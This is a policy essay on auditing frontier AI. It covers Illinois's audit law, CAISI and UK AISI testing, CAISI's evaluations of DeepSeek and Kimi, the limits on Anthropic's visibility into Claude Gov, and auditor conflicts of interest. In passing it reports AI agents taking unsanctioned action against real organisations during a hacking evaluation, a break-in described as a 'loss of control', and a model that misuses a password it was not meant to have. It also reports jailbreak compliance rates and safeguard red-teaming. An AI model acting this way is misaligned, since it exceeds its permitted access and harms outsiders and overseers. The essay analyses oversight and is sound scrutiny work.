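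The city did little to find offenders. It relied mainly on complaints, though rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision. It received two complaints in two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

SB 315 avoids the worst of these problems. Computing power and revenue determine which developers need an audit. From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the published audits to see which audits are missing. Developers will still calculate their own computing power, but there are so few of them that a false figure would be hard to hide. Auditors will have a legal right to the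 materials they need, which New York's auditors lacked.

The Illinois penalties are much larger than New York's but still small for the companies covered. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with a damning report might prefer to pay the fine, just as some New York employers preferred to risk one. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost up to $30 million.

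Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act leave the problem of lawsuits largely unsolved. SB 315 gives private citizens no right to sue under the Act, but it doesn't stop someone harmed by a model from using the audit as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act's immunity protects the verifier but not the developer. A developer's lawyers will therefore have the same reason to want a bland report as a New York employer's lawyers do, and they will help decide what is redacted.

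The EU Code comes closest to repeating the main mistake in New York's law, because it lets a signatory make the first judgement about whether its model is similar enough to a safe one to need no outside evaluator. Unlike a New York employer, the signatory has to explain that judgement to a regulator.

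## Can governments audit AI systems fairly, and who audits their own?

Under the Illinois law, developers will hire private auditors. A government could instead have its own staff examine the models, as governments already do with new airliners. Public auditors have clear advantages over private ones, but they answer to politicians, and some of the most closed AI systems belong to governments.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, nearly all American, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. It divides each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

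Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when a product could badly harm outsiders, when its risks were poorly understood, when checking compliance was expensive, and when the auditor had to see sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few companies, where an agency can keep up with the number of audits. Advanced AI fits most of this description, though people disagree about how much harm it could do. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most governance and security audits, and simpler black-box tests, to private firms under public oversight.

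An auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. A public body has no clients to lose, and a legislature can give it the power to demand access. Its staff can also hold security clearances, which matter when a test concerns biological weapons or military hacking. The main practical drawback is capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work, and public bodies can't easily move money and staff around.

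The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure the quality of the audits. It also covers only civilian audits and assumes that private companies will develop the AI. In this framework, independence mostly means independence from the company under audit. An agency can be independent of the company and still be under pressure from a minister who wants a particular answer.

### Government testers also need an invitation

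CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test closed models by agreement with the developers. They don't use the legal power to demand a model, which is the strongest advantage a public auditor can have. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

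Auditors can get extensive access even when it depends on a company's agreement. From May 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the testers could attack the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in the same period led to a fix within one business day.

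This was valuable work, but it was closer to helping a company than to auditing it. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but it was judging work it had taken part in. OpenAI also wrote the account of the collaboration, so the public learned about the flaws from OpenAI, after it had dealt with them. A full list of the flaws might have helped attackers, but a government tester could publish how many it found, how serious they were and how many remain.

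The UK institute does publish a good deal, including software for other evaluators and assessments of named models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across the models it had tested since November 2023, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The institute has also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took what UK AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It deserves credit for disclosing this, but it identified the incident and wrote the public account itself, so readers depend on its candour much as they depend on OpenAI's.

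Both bodies are close to the governments they serve. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Her two jobs probably help the findings reach policymakers, but they also make it awkward for the institute to publish something that embarrasses the prime minister.

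CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and describes itself as industry's main point of contact within the government. Hatheway objects to its closeness to industry and to its focus on national security, which leaves out subjects such as data privacy. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding and their own computing power. Her proposal would reduce political and commercial pressure, but the institutes would still need someone to give them access to closed models.

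### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are a good test of its neutrality, because the American government openly wants American companies to win. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI doesn't need a developer's consent to evaluate an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights. For example, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it chose itself.

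CAISI's first such evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

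Those measures are relevant to anyone choosing a model. CAISI also used a more political measure, counting how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The result is useful, and CAISI asked both groups of models the same questions. But a test that covers only one government's propaganda can't show whether American models repeat misleading claims from other governments, including the US government.

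The politics were clearest in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". No benchmark could establish the second claim, which would apply equally to a French or Canadian model.

The text of CAISI's next report, on Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, doesn't match its numbers. CAISI wrote that the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, in particular in hacking and mathematics, but its own table shows the largest gains in those two domains. Kimi scored 50.5% on one hacking test, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%. The two models tied on the other hacking test, and Kimi scored about 7 points higher on both mathematics tests. Kimi also beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on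 one of the mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but CAISI left this out of its written findings. The wording may well have been careless rather than slanted, and readers can catch the mismatch because CAISI published the table.

### Is DeepSeek eight months behind?

The most disputed result came in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests put it roughly level with models released two months earlier. The table gives CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and two American models.

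| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond, built by CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench, built by CAISI and not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
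| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined such scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were therefore about three times DeepSeek's, and GPT-5.5's were more than twelve times DeepSeek's. The best American model with an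 ability close to DeepSeek's was the eight-month-old GPT-5.

The result depends partly on how CAISI weights the tests. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek did badly, counted as much as all three mathematics tests, on which DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6. In simple averages of the scores in the table, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by about 5 points if every test counts equally and by about 8 if every domain does. CAISI's choice is defensible, because three similar mathematics competitions shouldn't dominate a general measure of ability, but an auditor who weighted every test equally would have found a smaller gap.

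The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between the US and China, but noted that an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap. The difference is a fair reason for caution about the trend, though it doesn't show that CAISI rigged anything.

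CAISI had already written in the evaluation that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them based on results. This would rule out the crudest kind of bias, but CAISI could still have chosen tests at the start that seemed likely to favour one side, and readers have only its word for the commitment. CAISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing its tests and weights before the next Chinese model comes out.

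CAISI also had a good reason to use private tests. If DeepSeek's training data included some of the public questions, that might explain why its model did better on the tests DeepSeek reported. But outsiders can't repeat a private test, even on a model they can download. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests the evaluation wasn't pure propaganda.

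The UK institute's tests of the same model provide a partial check on CAISI's estimate. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese open-weight model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV presented this as a finding about AI in general, but UK AISI measured only hacking ability, so its results are not directly comparable with CAISI's. They still suggest that CAISI's estimate of eight months is on the high side but not absurd, and they give more reason to doubt that the gap is widening.

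In July the two institutes worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared a week after the model's release. They used a public benchmark of hacking tasks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not take full control of a target system in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. A gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of weights. But the institutes named the Chinese model and not the American ones, so readers can't tell which companies' models are best at hacking.

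CAISI's measurements look more neutral than the US government's use of them. CAISI seems to give both countries' models the same tests, and it publishes enough detail about its results for critics to challenge them. The bias is mainly in which questions it has to ask and which results officials choose to promote.

### A review with unpublished rules

Outsiders have much less evidence for judging how the US government reviews American models. Hatheway describes a plan the White House was considering in May 2026 to give officials early access to new models so they could vet them before release. One option was to put the National Security Agency and other security officials in charge. The review would not necessarily have blocked a model's release.

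By August the administration had a framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor reported that officials described it to a handful of invited companies and said they would not publish it but would hold a public event later that month to promote it. People in the industry worried that companies that weren't invited would stay away from the reviews because they didn't know enough about them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

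A government should keep test questions about weapons secret, but it could publish the rules for its reviews without helping an attacker: which models it reviews, what access it asks for, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result. If those rules are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials ask the same of companies they like and companies they dislike.

This worry is plausible. In the same month, a federal court found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though an appeals court later rejected a similar claim in a related case. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would still want to know what else the government might do with the results.

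### What Anthropic can see on the Pentagon's networks

The facts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show that when a government puts a commercial model on its own network, the developer can't check how people use it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangements, most of which the two sides agree on.

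American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once a model is running there, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

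Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see whether the Pentagon complied, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. The government, by contrast, had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance.

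METR's team inside Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. Anthropic could show METR how it trained and tested Claude Gov, but not what soldiers and analysts later asked the model to do.

Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude for operational use, it and outside cloud providers check the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this process. Such tests can show whether a model works well enough for a task, but not whether an official later uses it for something the law or the contract forbids.

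### Two courts reach different conclusions

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance when they wrote existing law. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

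The Pentagon justified this in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In August the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means to do this. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation broke the law.

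On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the court applied a different, broader statute. The California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", but this statute covers any person who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive.

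The majority's evidence was that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks and Claude had refused requests from government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

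The two courts' findings about Anthropic's power over Claude can be reconciled, because Anthropic can shape a model before delivery but can't watch or control it afterwards. If the appeals ruling stands, a developer could be excluded from defence work for using its power to shape the model. A developer that wants to limit military use would then have only a contract, and no way to check whether the customer keeps to it.

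The case isn't over, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

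Hegseth reasonably objected to a supplier holding a veto over military decisions. Most people would rather have elected governments than software companies decide how to fight a war. But in January he ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services, and under that clause somebody other than the developer has to find out whether a use is lawful.

### Inspectors with clearances

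In the United States, part of the job of auditing the government's own AI belongs to inspectors general, who audit departments from within. They have legal access to their department's records, and their staff can hold clearances, so they don't depend on an invitation as METR does at OpenAI. The Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of the department's AI projects in 2020. It found that military organisations and contractors had not consistently applied basic security controls, such as strong passwords and vulnerability scans, and that the department needed a better way to track its AI projects.

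The inspector general published these useful findings even though they embarrassed the department. But the audit covered governance and data security, not how AI systems behaved or what people used them for, and it came years before the Pentagon gave chatbots to its staff. An audit of GenAI.mil or Claude Gov would have to examine prompts, answers and the decisions that followed.

The law also limits an inspector general's independence where military AI is most sensitive. The defense secretary, who runs the department under audit, can stop an audit that involves operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets if he judges this necessary for national security, but he must then give Congress his reasons. This is better than METR's silent exit because somebody outside the department learns that the audit has stopped, though the public may not.

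A national audit office is further removed from the departments it examines. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the Dutch government, reviewed nine algorithms used by public bodies and found that six failed to meet its basic requirements. One of the six was a system for predicting where crimes would happen, which the police had not checked for bias. The public could not have tested that system, just as it cannot test Claude Gov. The auditors reported the failure publicly without revealing how the system worked, which suggests that a government can allow a fairly frank public report on a closed system. Military and intelligence systems would need more secrecy, but an auditor could still publish which rules it checked and how many systems broke them.

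## Do auditors go easy on those they depend on?

The Netherlands Court of Audit can fail a police algorithm without worrying that the police will refuse future audits. Most auditors of AI companies do have to worry about losing access, or anything else the company provides. Few people think that METR or Apollo Research would fake a result, but it is harder to say whether an honest auditor judges a company more kindly when it depends on that company.

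### Money, access, friends and shares

The most familiar kind of dependence is financial. For example, a model might use a password it wasn't meant to have in 3 out of 100 test runs. An auditor could reasonably interpret this as an early sign of danger or as a fault in the test. If blaming the test is more likely to keep the client, the auditor may find that interpretation slightly more convincing, even without thinking about the fee.

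An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still go easy on it to keep access to future models. For example, it might contest the two worst redactions and accept eight smaller ones. Each decision is reasonable, but together they make the report milder than the evidence warrants.

Careers and friendships influence individual auditors more than auditing organisations. An auditor who spends months in a company's offices hears the engineers' explanations every day, likes many of the engineers and may hope to work there later. Such ties can also make auditors harsher if they once worked for the company and left unhappy.

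Finally, an auditor who owns shares in a company loses money if an unfavorable report lowers the share price. This conflict is strongest inside the companies, where staff who judge a model's safety are often paid partly in shares. Outside auditors can have a weaker conflict of the same kind, because so much of the stock market now depends on AI.

All of these pressures can influence small decisions about how hard to look for problems. Suppose an auditor accepts reassuring results at once but rechecks every alarming result three times, because a false alarm would damage relations with the company. If each recheck has a 10% chance of wrongly explaining away a real problem, the auditor will dismiss about 27% of the real problems it first detected (1 − 0.9³). Rechecking is good scientific practice, and the auditor may feel especially careful, but rechecking only the alarming results biases the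 audit in the company's favor.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this sort of process "moral seduction". They developed their theory to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Factory inspections in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed the reports were unreliable.

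Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 of them into the new system at random and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
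2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average, too little to cover the cost of taking all the readings.
3. Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

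Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to check a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the old system's reports wrongly put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives the figures for particulates, a form of air pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just under the limit, where only 19% belonged. A reading just under the limit probably attracted less attention than a very low one.

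Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, which brought the rate down to about 6%. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far above the limit, which gave the dirtiest plants good reason to improve.

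Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that the same firms reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned to, which can't be explained by good auditors replacing bad ones.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They had some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but they argue that each change depends on the others to work. Without repeat checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor extra for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, whatever the checks found. And an auditor whose fee is too small can't afford to take any measurements.

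### Bias in people who are trying to be fair

Many of the Gujarat auditors presumably knew that their reports were false. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman looked for a subtler effect in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor.

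Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This difference was modest but statistically significant, while a similar difference in the auditors' own valuations was not significant. The difference in approvals appeared even though the client was imaginary and nobody's income depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

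Two more experiments used paid volunteers, most of them young, instead of professionals. In each group of four, one person played the buyer of a fictional company, another played the seller, and each had an adviser. The advisers commented on their clients' valuations and then privately gave the experimenters their own estimates. They earned a bonus if their estimates were close to the $14 million that impartial experts had settled on. In one experiment, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

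Paying the advisers a flat fee did not significantly reduce this bias, though the groups were small and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The advisers also badly underestimated their bias. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the other experiment, some advisers never met their clients and others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The bias appeared in every group and did not differ significantly between them, so being on someone's side seems to have been enough to produce it, even without a personal relationship.

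These advisers began as advocates, which an auditor shouldn't be. The closest parallel in AI is an evaluator that helps a company improve its safeguards and then judges the result, as the UK AI Security Institute did with OpenAI.

Evidence from real markets offers some support too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

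### How far the evidence applies to AI

The Gujarat experiment suggests that better incentives make auditors much more honest, while the laboratory experiments suggest that a flat fee still leaves a good deal of bias. These findings are compatible because a pollution reading is a number that another person with the same equipment can check ten days later.

A second team could check some findings about AI by rerunning a fifth of an evaluator's tests, provided the company had kept the same checkpoint, or by classifying a sample of the same transcripts again. But no instrument can measure whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low". An auditor has to judge that by weighing many pieces of ambiguous evidence, so repeat checks help less and unconscious bias can affect the verdict more.

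The basic arrangement does carry over, because an AI company also decides which auditors to let in and whether to let them back. The Illinois audit law bars auditors with financial ties to the developer, but it lets the developer choose the auditor, as Gujarat let the plants choose theirs. An auditor known for leniency could attract more business under such a law.

In other respects, the comparison favours AI evaluators. Some auditors in Gujarat sold reports for as little as $200 to customers who needed only the paperwork, and the regulator barely read them. METR and its peers publish under their own names for expert readers, and their donors would presumably object to a whitewash. Many of their staff took the job because they were worried about AI, which, if anything, is a reason to expect them to be strict.

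The drop in pollution is the finding least likely to carry over to AI audits. In the year before the experiment, almost 10% of the plants had temporarily lost water or electricity as a penalty. An American AI company that received a damning report today would face bad publicity but no comparable penalty.

The reform also left plants able to switch on their filters only for the audit, because auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance. AI models that recognise a test pose a similar problem, even for a perfectly independent auditor.

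### METR can refuse the money but still needs the access

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on AI companies for money. It refuses their fees and can't accept donations from their employees or at their employees' direction. Its funders include The Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED; foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In its public statement on conflicts of interest, METR promises to reduce them where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant reports.

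In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 0.6% of that sum. METR could have paid for it, so the gift itself probably had little influence. But only OpenAI can give METR an unreleased model, a thousand raw transcripts or an invitation to OpenAI's offices.

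METR has been unusually frank about this effect. Besides what it admits about the drafting of the Hugging Face report, METR discloses in the Frontier Risk Report that companies had removed several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. METR did not qualify its redaction statement as a result. A reader commented under the online summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

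METR has a motive beyond self-interest. It believes the public will learn more over the years if companies keep sharing evidence voluntarily, and this may well be right. But the same argument applies to every report, since there is always a next investigation to protect. METR stands by its conclusions, so readers who take it at its word should trust those more than the tone, and assume that the full evidence looked somewhat worse for the companies than the published version does.

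Many readers may not make this adjustment. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, as summarised by Management And Accounting Web, doubt that investors can accurately allow for an auditor's disclosed conflict of interest. They add that disclosure could increase the auditor's bias, perhaps because people feel freer once they have given a warning. METR's disclosure is still much better than silence, but it doesn't remove the pressure.

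The best evidence that companies haven't captured METR is its record of criticizing them, above all its judgment in May that Anthropic's risk report didn't support the report's own conclusion. Anthropic gave METR far deeper access five months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR had agreed that the risk was low, and a company can forgive criticism of its reasoning more easily than a call to stop using its best model.

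### Should a charity charge AI companies?

AVERI, the institute that promotes auditing, has a policy similar to METR's. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free model use from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. It took no compensation for its test of Google's Gemini model. With six suppliers, AVERI depends less on any one of them, although all six might prefer lighter audits.

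FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, takes the opposite view of fees. In *We are committed to transparency*, it explains that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, and offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. It also publishes its financial statements and promises "strict independence safeguards".

FAR.AI has a point, because when METR works for free, its donors pay for scrutiny that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford. A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the client, but the strength of that reason depends on how much of the evaluator's income the fee provides. An organisation could manage without OpenAI as a client if OpenAI provided 2% of its income, but not if it provided 60%. Evaluators that charge should therefore publish the share of their income that comes from each company they assess.

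### When a client might buy the evaluator

A for-profit evaluator has to satisfy its owners as well as its clients. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, raised $150 million in February 2026 from investors including B Capital, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). Investors at that valuation expect Goodfire to sell a lot of technology or eventually be acquired.

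OpenAI looked into buying Goodfire that summer. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, relays a report by The Information on the talks. OpenAI was investigating its models' security incidents and hoped Goodfire's technology would help it understand them. A senior executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. Sam Altman took part in the discussions. They ended without a purchase because Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run.

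Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire is therefore assessing OpenAI, which recently wanted to buy it, while Anthropic owns some of Goodfire's shares. The two interests conflict, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

Goodfire turned down $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but its reported reasons were commercial, so a higher offer might succeed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets readers draw their own conclusions about the company's motives. Even if Goodfire's staff never discussed a sale with anyone at OpenAI, they could see that an embarrassing report could make one less likely. This would matter most if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent proof that its models were safe.

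In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a respected software security auditor (Protos, *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*). Trail of Bits had already worked with OpenAI on a security programme, and in 2023 it audited World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. If OpenAI bought the firm, rival AI developers would have to show their weaknesses to a competitor's subsidiary or find another auditor. Purchases like this reduce the supply of independent auditors, even if the auditors do nothing wrong.

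OpenAI also has more reason than before to want friendly assessors. In November California's attorney general sued the company, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A reassuring outside report would help OpenAI defend itself in court, where the attorney general could use a critical one against it.

### Which remedies have been tested?

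The proposed remedies address different kinds of dependence, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Evidence | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Money | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | Somebody has to collect the money and share it out |
| Companies pay but don't choose | Money, and part of the need for access | No separate test | Somebody else has to choose |
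| Random assignment | Money and future access | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | Few auditors, with different skills |
| Rotation | Future access and friendships | Gujarat's old system had it on paper and still failed | Each new auditor starts from scratch |
| Cooling-off periods | Careers | Not part of the Gujarat experiment | A small pool of specialists |
| Liability | None directly; it makes leniency riskier | Gujarat's old system had penalties on paper and still failed | Proving that an auditor was wrong |

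Pooled funding breaks the link between a company's money and the verdict it gets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a regulator or an industry body could run the pool, and that even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. They don't recommend any one system, because there is so little evidence. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the pool's money themselves and the plants paid nothing, so it isn't a full test of a levy.

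Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This would work best for ordinary harms. An insurer never pays more than the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that uses up the policy and one that is a hundred times worse.

Each company could instead pay for its own audit while someone else selects the auditor, an idea Miles Brundage has raised alongside pooled funding. According to MINT Research, he is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting towards companies' money and weak standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing. The arrangement depends on who selects the auditor, which could be a regulator or perhaps a board committee that doesn't answer to the managers under review.

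Random assignment is a strict version of the same idea, since auditors can't win business under it by being lenient. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms that did much the same work. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of leading AI systems, and they have different specialities. If a lottery sent biosecurity experts to inspect a training run, the audit would be independent but poor. A regulator could still choose at random among the two or three teams qualified for each task, as long as the law required the company to admit the chosen team.

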